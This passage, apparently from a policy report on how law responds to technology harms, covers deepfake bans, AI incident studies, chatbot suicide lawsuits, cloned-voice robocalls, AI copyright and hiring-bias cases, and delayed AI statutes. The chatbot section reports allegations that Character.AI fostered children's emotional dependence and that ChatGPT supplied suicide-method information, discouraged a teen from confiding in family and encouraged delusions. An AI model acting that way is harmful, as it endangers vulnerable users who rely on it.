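Targeting the tools is harder in the United States. In 2026 Minnesota banned nudification technology, and in July xAI asked a federal court to block the law under the First Amendment. Techdirt, which has no sympathy for xAI, called the law badly drafted and far too broad. The case would be the first real test of whether a state can ban the tool as well as the act.

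South Korean police recorded about 180 deepfake sex crimes in 2023 and about 1,200 in 2024. In the year to October 2025, which began just after the amendment took effect, they recorded about 1,550. Some of the rise must come from more reporting by victims and more investigation by police, and possession is now also a crime. These figures are not evidence that the law made the images rarer, but they don't rule it out.

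Most counts of the images show growth, though none isolates the effect of a law. People uploaded 113,000 deepfakes to 35 websites in the first nine months of 2023, before most states had acted, according to researchers cited by MultiState. That was 54 percent more than in all of 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Britain had outlawed such videos three decades earlier, but better video generators had since reached the public, and many of the people who make the videos live outside Britain.

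It is too early to say much about the EU ban. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU one day after the ban began to apply, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

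## AI cases in which the law is still unsettled

When legislators banned sexual deepfakes, they had a clear victim, an act they could define and little opposition to the law. With other AI harms, at least one of these is usually missing, and the person harmed often faces a company that argues it broke no law. Databases of AI incidents give a rough idea of how often the law changes after an incident.

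### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository both collect news reports of harm involving AI, from car crashes to voice scams. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied what happened afterwards, using all 1,060 complete entries that volunteers had submitted to the AIAAIC repository before December 2024. They first read 200 entries in which somebody had done more than issue a statement, and from these they listed ten kinds of response, including investigations, lawsuits, compensation, and changes in law or policy. They then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, look for each kind of response in every entry.

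The model found a change in law or policy in 79 incidents, or 7.45 percent. This category includes companies' changes to their own policies, such as TikTok publishing its privacy policy in Dutch. Governments led the change in 54 incidents, about 5 percent of all incidents. The party responsible for the harm made a public statement in 51 percent of incidents, and someone took legal action in 17 percent.

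The 5 percent figure could be too high or too low. The model agreed with human coders on 87 percent of the responses they checked, which is a weak basis for counting something rare. If it had wrongly reported a change in law or policy in 5 percent of entries, those errors would account for 53 of the 79. The figure could also be too low because legislatures had hardly had time to respond to incidents from 2024, so some changes were still to come. The repository also relies on news coverage, which favors the harms that legislators are most likely to hear about.

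*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reports a higher number, but it counts investigations and fines together with new statutes. The study used a model to read 9,705 entries from three collections, including one run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The model found "regulatory, policy and legal mandates" in about 17 percent of the entries in both the AIAAIC and OECD collections. It read only one article per entry, often the first, and an early news report can't mention a law that passes a year later.

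Court rulings seem to be only one of several ways these harms come to light. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams and deliberate misuse. An organization's own monitoring caught the problem in 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings exposed the other 95 percent. Companies probably catch a larger share than this, because problems they fix quietly seldom reach a news database.

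*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines who was responsible in 962 incidents. In 9.4 percent, nobody knew who had built or used the system, and four-fifths of those cases involved deepfakes. These incidents prompted the strongest demands for legislation, and the fake nudes at a New Jersey high school were among the most prominent. Incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system often drew little formal response.

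One possible reason is that victims who can't identify a wrongdoer have nobody to sue, so they turn to legislators. Victims of a known company can sue, which takes longer and may show that existing law is enough. The study measured public demands rather than statutes, so it can't confirm this explanation. Chatbots are a partial exception, because families have sued known companies while legislatures were already writing new laws.

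### Chatbots and self-harm

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the company had designed the app to make children emotionally dependent on it and had not protected them when they talked about suicide.

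In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a lawsuit over a death allegedly caused by a chatbot app. She allowed claims about the app's design to proceed under product liability law, which holds companies liable for harm caused by defective products. The company argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot tells users, but the judge was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her reasoning in this case.

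The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says he violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. More families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs in these cases, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

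State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. States have long been able to sue companies for misleading consumers, so these cases may show that older law already covers some of the harm.

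Two state legislatures acted while the law was still unsettled. In May 2025 New York passed a law requiring operators of AI companions to have a procedure for responding when users express thoughts of suicide. California followed with SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, just under a year after Garcia sued and 48 days after the Raines did.

SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000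 per violation, whichever is greater. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

No court had found a gap before either state acted, and the one significant ruling had favored the family. Publicity prompted these laws, especially publicity from parents such as Garcia, who campaigned for SB 243. Even if existing product liability law covers such deaths, a statute has the advantage of setting out companies' duties before somebody dies. But SB 243 does not settle the pending cases, because it applies only from 2026. It is also unclear how far its definition covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which many people use for companionship although OpenAI sells it for many other uses.

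Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage harm such as suicide. Technology companies had opposed it, and Newsom said it might amount to a complete ban for minors. The bill he signed required procedures and warnings, which some companies already had.

### The robocalls in Biden's voice

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It urged them to stay home and save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI.

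On February 8, 2024, 18 days after a robocall imitating President Biden's voice reached New Hampshire voters, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act generally forbids calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them. That wording was broad enough that the FCC did not need a new statute. Publicity about the robocall prompted the ruling, though the FCC had already begun asking about AI calls the previous November.

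The FCC's ruling that cloned voices are "artificial" under the 1991 Act now carries less weight in court. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the agency's reading of the Act when one private party sues another. A company in such a suit can now argue that the cloned voices it uses are not artificial. It would probably lose, because they fit the ordinary meaning of the word so well.

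The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a 2010 law that forbids disguising the number a call comes from. New Hampshire prosecutors charged him with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls and said he wanted to warn the public about AI. He argued that the primary did not count as an election, because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts it considered.

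The acquittal may mean that the state's election laws did not cover the calls, or only that the jurors had doubts about this unusual primary. Juries do not give reasons, and the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal, so no higher court will interpret the statutes in this case. A failed prosecution can therefore leave it unclear whether the law has a gap. New Hampshire had already passed two laws in 2024, before the trial. One made it a crime to use a deepfake to harm someone, and the other required disclosure of deceptive AI in political advertising.

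### Getty Images and models trained abroad

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, accusing it of copying millions of Getty's pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying that takes place in the UK. Getty dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025 because it could not show that any of the training had happened there.

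Getty's remaining copyright argument concerned imports. The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 prohibits importing an "infringing copy" for business. An infringing copy can be an article made abroad, if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because training it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court rejected this argument. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, such as a model that people download. But she held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. Training had adjusted the model's numerical settings in response to the photographs without storing them. Getty won only a narrow point about trademarks, because some early versions of the model had produced images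 with Getty's watermark. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question.

On this reading, a company can train a model on copied photographs in a country that allows it and then offer the model in Britain without a license. Whether that is a gap depends partly on whether one thinks the photographers should be paid, and the two industries disagree about that. A week after the ruling, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because users could retrieve the lyrics with simple prompts. The two decisions concerned different models and evidence, but they show that much may depend on whether a court thinks a model has memorized the work.

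Parliament had considered the question before the ruling. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted to apply British copyright law to AI models with links to the UK, wherever the copying took place. The government opposed the change, and the House of Commons removed it. After months of argument between the two chambers, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 only required the government, on this question, to publish a report that considered models trained abroad.

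In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the UK government dropped its earlier preference for letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected, and it did not choose another approach. It proposed no immediate change in copyright law, which left the courts to decide how the law applies to models trained abroad.

*Getty* is the only one of this section's four disputes in which a court clearly exposed a gap, and it is also the one the legislature has done the least about. As in the older copyright cases, the side that benefits from the gap has little reason to hurry, and the government does not want to offend either industry. Publicity about chatbots and robocalls led to new rules within weeks or months because hardly anyone defended the conduct.

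### Hiring software and *Mobley v. Workday*

Federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, but it is unclear whether a company that sells screening software is either. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday itself on February 21, 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The complaint in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

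The court at first seemed about to expose a gap in the law. In January 2024 it dismissed the suit because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, but it let him try again. He then argued that Workday was an indirect employer or the employers' agent, according to the law firm Proskauer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory for claims of disparate impact, meaning that the software screened out a protected group more often than others, whether or not anyone intended it. She reasoned that employers had delegated part of their traditional hiring role to the software, which did more than apply their criteria by rote.

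In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join his age discrimination claim. The group covers people who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. Workday speculated that it could include hundreds of millions of people. The company says its software does not recommend or screen out applicants. The judge pointed out that one of its tools rates how well an applicant's skills match the job, from "strong" to "low". An applicant with a low rating, the judge said, might count as someone the software had not recommended.

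Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order in March 2026 changed little. On June 22, 2026, Lin let Mobley and the other plaintiffs add claims under California law for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software treats gaps in work history as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its technology looks only at job qualifications. After more than three years, the court has decided that existing law can apply to a software company, but not whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

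The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, backed Mobley's claim in 2024. It later deleted its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Federal agencies played a visible part in most of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge studied. If a higher court rejects the agent theory, the commission may not ask Congress to restore it.

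Congress has already left one related gap open. Federal appeals courts covering parts of the Southeast and the Midwest held in 2016 and 2019 that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. In 2021 the House voted 224 to 200 for a bill to override those rulings, but the Senate did not pass it. A 50-year-old applicant rejected by the same software could therefore have a disparate impact claim in San Francisco but not in Chicago or Atlanta.

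### Laws enacted and then postponed

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act on May 17, 2024, while *Mobley* was still at an early stage. No court had ruled that existing law failed to cover biased software, and no single scandal had prompted the bill. The act required companies that made or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They also had to assess the systems' effects and notify the people concerned.

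Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Governor Polis had signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it. They could not agree on how, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed it to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to block it. On May 14 the state replaced the Act with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

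Colorado's new AI law drops much of the 2024 Act. *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that banks, for example, will have to tell customers when AI plays a part in a decision, show them the data used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. These rights help people who have already been refused, whereas the 2024 Act tried to make companies look for discrimination beforehand.

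The new date may not hold either. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for October 26, 2026, but that enforcement was suspended as a result of xAI's suit. Illinois passed a narrower law in August 2024, amending its civil rights statute to cover employers' use of AI that has a discriminatory effect. The change took effect on schedule in January 2026.

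The EU has postponed a much larger set of rules. Its AI Act classes systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and similar uses as high-risk, and requires companies that supply them to manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, the amendment that also banned nudification apps entered into force. It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

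| Law | Became law | Original date for the main duties | Current date | Time until it takes effect, original and current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act, replaced in 2026 | May 17, 2024 | February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 20 months, now 31 |
| EU high-risk duties, separate systems | August 1, 2024 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 24 months, now 40 |
| EU high-risk duties, AI in regulated products | August 1, 2024 | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 36 months, now 48 |

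The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards for complying with the law were not ready, and a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But a long period before a law takes effect also gives its opponents time to organize, and opponents in both Colorado and the EU pressed for a delay. A study that measured only the time to enactment would count both as quick, because they legislated before any court had exposed a gap, even though job applicants there still have none of the protection that legislators voted for in 2024.

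### Congress and the state laws

In December 2026 members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | Who backs it | What distinguishes it |
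|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways |

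These proposals are mainly about dangerous capabilities, so they would do little to settle the four disputes. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it could give some victims a claim without a long argument over whether a chatbot is a product. If Congress passed that draft in January 2027, most of its provisions would take effect 18 months later, in the middle of 2028.

Passage also looks difficult. A bill that President Trump opposed would need two-thirds of both chambers. Trump said in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), though earlier that month he had told reporters he did not mind guardrails. Only one Republican backs any of the three proposals, so none is close to the 60 votes it would probably need in the Senate.

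Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been the other main question in Congress. After the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, supporters tried and failed to add a similar provision to that year's defense bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that criticized Colorado's law by name and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't displace a state statute by itself, but this one also called for a proposal to Congress that would. The proposal would exempt laws that protect children, which would probably spare much of SB 243.

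Congress has not passed a general preemption law, and none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. States have continued to legislate. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed an AI safety law modeled on those of California and New York and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass one, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

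Even if Congress never acts, a company that expects a federal law to override a state's rules has a reason to delay complying and to ask for another postponement. State legislators also have to write laws that could survive a constitutional challenge, which xAI and others can bring whether or not Congress acts.

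## Whether the new law works once it is passed

Colorado and the EU postponed their AI laws before anyone could rely on them. A new law that takes effect on time can also fail in the courts that have to apply it. When Congress overrides a Supreme Court decision, the decision stays in the law reports, and a judge who finds it there has to know that Congress has since changed the statute.

### How often courts go on citing overridden decisions

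*After the Override* (Broughman and Widiss, 2017) compares what happens to Supreme Court decisions after Congress overrides them with what happens after the Court overrules them. Broughman and Widiss collected decisions that were overridden or overruled between 1985 and 2011, taking the overridden ones from Christiansen and Eskridge's list. Their control group was decisions on similar subjects and from similar years that neither Congress nor the Court had rejected.

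They then counted how often other courts cited each decision, generally from five years before the event to ten years after it. They used Shepard's, a citation service that labels each later mention as positive, neutral or negative, and subtracted the negative mentions from the rest. They divided each year's total by the decision's average before the event. For example, a decision that averaged 20 net citations a year before the event and received 5 in a later year would score 0.25 for that year.

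A decision's citation score fell quickly after the Supreme Court overruled it. When Congress overrode a decision, the score fell on average about as slowly as in the control group, where citations fade simply because decisions age. *Communication Breakdown* (Widiss, 2020) reports that courts still widely cited most overridden decisions as controlling ten years later.

The two researchers tested several innocent explanations for the difference. Because an override may reject only part of a decision, they graded how completely and openly Congress or the Court had rejected each decision. Fuller rejection reduced citations more, but overrulings had a larger effect than overrides at every grade. The pattern held in a random subset when they counted only citations to the rejected points of law. They also left out the year of the override or overruling and the next two years, when courts still properly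 apply the old rule to older disputes. The judges' ideology did not seem to explain the difference.

A citation count cannot prove that any particular court made a mistake, because a court can cite an overruled decision for a point that is still good law. But courts mostly stop citing overruled decisions.

Citations to overridden precedents fell faster after restorative overrides than after overrides that updated or clarified the law. If judges were resisting Congress, we would expect the opposite, because Congress passes a restorative override when it thinks the Court was wrong. Broughman and Widiss therefore suspect that judges often don't know about an override or can't tell how far it goes. This is a problem for laws that respond to new technology, since most of them are updates.

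### Why overridden decisions survive

In *Shadow Precedents and the Separation of Powers*, Widiss (2009) calls overridden decisions that courts continue to follow "shadow precedents". Her leading example is the 1976 ruling on pregnancy benefits, which Congress rejected two years later. The new law covered "pregnancy, childbirth, or related medical conditions". Courts then had to decide whether an employer discriminates based on sex when it penalizes breastfeeding or leaves contraception out of its health plan. Some judges thought Congress had adopted the reasoning of the 1976 dissenters. Others treated the new law as an exception and applied the 1976 majority's reasoning to everything outside it.

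The same problem arises when Congress amends one statute but leaves similar wording in another. In 1991 it changed what workers must prove about an employer's motives under the main job discrimination law, and a House committee expected courts to read the other discrimination laws the same way. But in 2009 the Supreme Court adopted a stricter test for age discrimination, treating Congress's failure to amend the age law as deliberate. The Take It Down Act has the same weakness because its removal provisions do not mention digital forgeries.

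Research tools cause some of the confusion. Westlaw and Lexis often take years to flag an overridden decision, and Westlaw reserves its red flag for decisions that a court of the same or higher rank has declared displaced. A Supreme Court decision that Congress has overridden therefore usually gets a red flag only if the Supreme Court declares it displaced, and Widiss found that only about 20 percent of these decisions have one.

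Habit can also weaken a new law, because lawyers and judges often start with the leading case instead of the current text of the statute. Widiss studied this using the ADA Amendments Act of 2008, a bipartisan law that named and rejected two Supreme Court decisions that had defined disability narrowly. She read rulings from 2013 to 2015 about events after the Act took effect. Total citations of the two decisions had dropped sharply, but she regularly found courts applying parts of them that the Act had plainly rejected.

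Some of these rulings did not mention the Act. Others acknowledged it but wrongly said that the relevant part of the old law survived, or followed an appeals court ruling that had relied on the rejected decisions. Some of the workers had no lawyer to point out the mistakes, and other courts then copied some of them. In many cases the worker might have lost anyway.

Widiss wants courts to presume that an override displaces the old decision's reasoning as well as its result, and that it also governs similar wording in other statutes. Good evidence that Congress meant something narrower would overcome either presumption. She advises judges to start with the statute and to say explicitly when it has displaced a precedent, which prompts the research services to flag the case. She also wants Congress to name the decisions it is overriding in the statute, though sponsors who hope to avoid a fight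 may refuse.

### How judges treat the overrides they notice

Christiansen and Eskridge reached a more encouraging result by reading published opinions that interpreted the new provisions. Courts gave more than three-quarters of the 286 overrides a normal reading, neither broadening nor narrowing the text. Courts agreed immediately on the meaning of two-thirds of the overrides. Among overrides with enough rulings to judge, courts had agreed on 99 percent within five to ten years. For example, the *Santos* fix gave prosecutors a workable rule, as appeals judges have acknowledged.

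The two findings are more compatible than they first appear, because a citation count catches courts that never mention the new law, while a study of opinions interpreting that law misses them. Judges seem to apply most overrides properly once they know about them. Both sets of scholars also worry about what happens to statutes that Congress did not amend. Christiansen and Eskridge suggest that Congress use the general statute on how to read federal laws to tell courts not to draw conclusions from differences in wording on a given issue.

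Scholars agree less about how much dispute remains after an override. Widiss cites Jeb Barnes's book *Overruled?* (2004), which found that judges often continued to disagree, especially in fields where the parties disagree. Her own examples come from one such field, employment discrimination, so they probably overstate the problem for bankruptcy or copyright.

Judges also soften laws they consider harsh. In 1996 Congress replaced a flexible rule on when state prisoners could challenge their convictions with a one-year deadline. Over the next fifteen years, almost every federal appeals court allowed exceptions for fairness, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2010. Agencies can make a law clearer. When Congress gave livestock sellers some protection against a meatpacker's bankruptcy, the Department of Agriculture issued detailed rules on what both sides should do.

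In 1991 a British trial judge ruled that the Computer Misuse Act, the country's hacking law, applied only to people who used one computer to get into another. The judge therefore acquitted Sean Cropp, who had keyed an unauthorized discount into a former employer's computerized till. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading of the Act in 1992, but the acquittal stood.

### People harmed before the patch

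The leading case on whether a new civil law covers earlier conduct is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as the garage mechanics' case. Barbara Landgraf quit her job at a Texas plastic bag factory in 1986 after a co-worker repeatedly harassed her. The trial judge found that the harassment had happened but had not forced her to resign. Federal law then offered victims back pay but no damages, so she received nothing. While she was appealing, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 gave victims of intentional discrimination a right to damages.

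The Court ruled 8–1 that she could not use the new right. Its test has two steps:

1. If Congress has clearly stated which cases the new law covers, courts follow that.
2. If it has not, the court asks whether applying the law would take away rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to finished transactions. If so, the law does not apply to those events.

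The justices thought people should be able to know the law before they act. They also worried that legislators might use retroactive laws to punish unpopular groups. Both concerns are weaker when the conduct was already illegal, as sexual harassment was in 1986, but the Court held that allowing damages still increased the employer's liability for what it had done.

Despite the presumption, courts can generally apply a new law to pending cases if it governs only procedure or jurisdiction, or if it authorizes an order about future conduct. Someone harmed before the law passed therefore usually can't get damages under it, but may be able to get an order stopping a harm that continues. The Take It Down Act will probably work this way. Prosecutors cannot charge a person for posting a sexual deepfake before May 2025, but a platform that receives a request today to remove that image probably has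 to do so within 48 hours, just as it would for a new one.

Courts can do more than legislatures for people harmed before the law changes. As Widiss points out, when the Supreme Court overrules one of its own decisions, the new interpretation usually applies to all pending disputes, including those about earlier events. When a legislature overrides a decision by statute, courts normally still apply the old rule to disputes about earlier events, and may do so for years.

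### Patches that courts strike down

Courts rarely strike down a law that Congress passes to override their reading of a statute. Christiansen and Eskridge found only a few such cases. The most dramatic involved the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Congress had cut off their access to federal court in two overrides, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional.

Laws that close gaps exposed by new technology are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge when the harm comes from words, pictures or recordings, because the First Amendment protects most of these, including many false statements. The 2002 ruling on virtual child abuse images is an early example, and several recent laws have run into the same problem.

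| Law | Signed | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, on people who post election deepfakes | September 17, 2024 | Blocked after 15 days; struck down August 29, 2025 |
| California AB 2655, on platforms that carry them | September 17, 2024 | Struck down August 2025; on appeal in March 2026 |
| California's online design rules for children | September 15, 2022 | Blocked September 2023; block partly lifted March 12, 2026 |
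| Texas age checks on pornography sites | June 12, 2023 | Blocked August 2023; upheld June 27, 2025 |
| Mississippi age checks on social media | April 30, 2024 | Blocked July 2024; in force during the lawsuit from August 2025 |

#### Election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, posted a parody campaign video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom cited the video when he signed AB 2839, though legislators had introduced the bill in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

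California's law barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing deceptive election material in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. It took effect immediately, and Kohls sued the same day. A federal judge blocked it on October 2, about a month before the 2024 presidential election.

In his final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the federal trial judge, John Mendez, accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that the law reached much too far. It discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that might hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that might help one. It was also broader than the old laws on defamation and fraud, because it covered material that was merely likely to cause harm. Anyone who received a fake could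 sue over it, and the judge found the law too vague for speakers to know what it banned.

California's law let satirists escape liability by labeling their work as manipulated. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported that the judge thought this would "kill the joke" and ruled that the state could not compel such speech. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by lawyers for Kohls, the plaintiff, adds that the required label was too large to fit on his videos. A narrower law might survive, perhaps one that let only the person depicted sue and required proof of actual harm.

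AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Mendez struck it down the same month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Elon Musk's X was among the challengers. Mendez ruled that the 2024 law was preempted by section 230, a patch from 1996 that overrides conflicting state law. California appealed that September. In March 2026 the challengers filed a brief that defended the section 230 ruling and argued that the law also violates the First Amendment.

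A trial judge's ruling in California does not bind courts elsewhere, and many other states have laws on political deepfakes. Kohls and a state legislator also sued over Minnesota's law. In January 2025, a federal judge there declined to block it, because Kohls's labeled parodies fell outside the law and the legislator had waited too long to sue. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

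Laws on sexual deepfakes are easier to defend in court. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, mainly because such laws protect privacy and restrict little public debate. That reasoning applies less directly to faked images, which do not reveal private facts about the victim, but the injury is much the same.

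#### Minors online

Laws that protect children online have had mixed results. California's 2022 law requires online services that children are likely to use to estimate their users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, has kept much of the law blocked in court. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win its challenge to the age-estimation rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). The judges based their ruling on the evidence they had at the time, so NetChoice may get another chance with stronger evidence.

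In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from minors, and that checking adults' ages burdens their rights only incidentally.

Social media is harder to regulate because most of what minors see there is lawful speech. In the spring of 2025, federal judges struck down Arkansas and Ohio laws that required parental consent for minors' accounts. That August, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while a lawsuit against it continued. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with that order but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Courts could still strike it down after years of enforcement.

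### Laws that go unenforced or out of date

A new law can fail because courts overlook it, read it too narrowly or strike it down. Even if it survives in court, it can have little effect because nobody enforces it or because the technology has changed.

The No Electronic Theft Act became law in December 1997 so that people who gave away pirated software could be prosecuted. Seventeen months later, members of Congress complained at a hearing that prosecutors had not brought any cases under it. The first conviction came in August 1999, when a University of Oregon student pleaded guilty. Victims of small-scale piracy could still sue, but a criminal law depends on prosecutors to enforce it, and they may have other priorities.

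Christiansen and Eskridge advise Congress to consider more carefully who will enforce a new law. An agency can write detailed rules and respond to current politics, which is useful if legislators trust it. Courts are safer if legislators fear that a later president or an industry will control the agency. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's retreat on AI in hiring shows the risk of relying on an agency, while Derek Mobley can pursue his own suit against Workday whatever the commission does.

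The Computer Misuse Act also needed updating, even though it treats the word "computer" flexibly. In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a computer with traffic until it stops working, often without breaking in. David Lennon, a teenager, sent about five million emails to a company that had dismissed him. A judge threw out the case in 2005, reasoning that an email server exists to receive emails, so sending them was not unauthorized. A higher court reversed the decision in 2006, and Parliament rewrote the offense that year to remove the doubt. The new wording took effect in October 2008, 18 years after the original Act.

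Legislatures had to legislate again on sexual deepfakes much sooner, after about four years in South Korea and less than two in Britain. Each country wrote its first law when the main worry was people publishing the images, before cheap tools let many more people make them in private.

Some of these failures are easier to repair than others. A lawyer can revive an overlooked law by citing it in the next case, and the Court of Appeal corrected the misreading in Cropp's case within about a year. But when a law is unconstitutional or out of date, the legislature has to start again, and people whom the new technology harms in the meantime have no more legal protection than the first victims had.

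## Whether later legislation is fast enough for AI harms

The harm that occurs while a legislature delays depends on how quickly people adopt the technology. If the number of users stays the same, doubling the delay roughly doubles the harm, but if the number of users keeps doubling, about as much harm occurs in each doubling period as in all the earlier ones combined.

### How harm builds up during the delay

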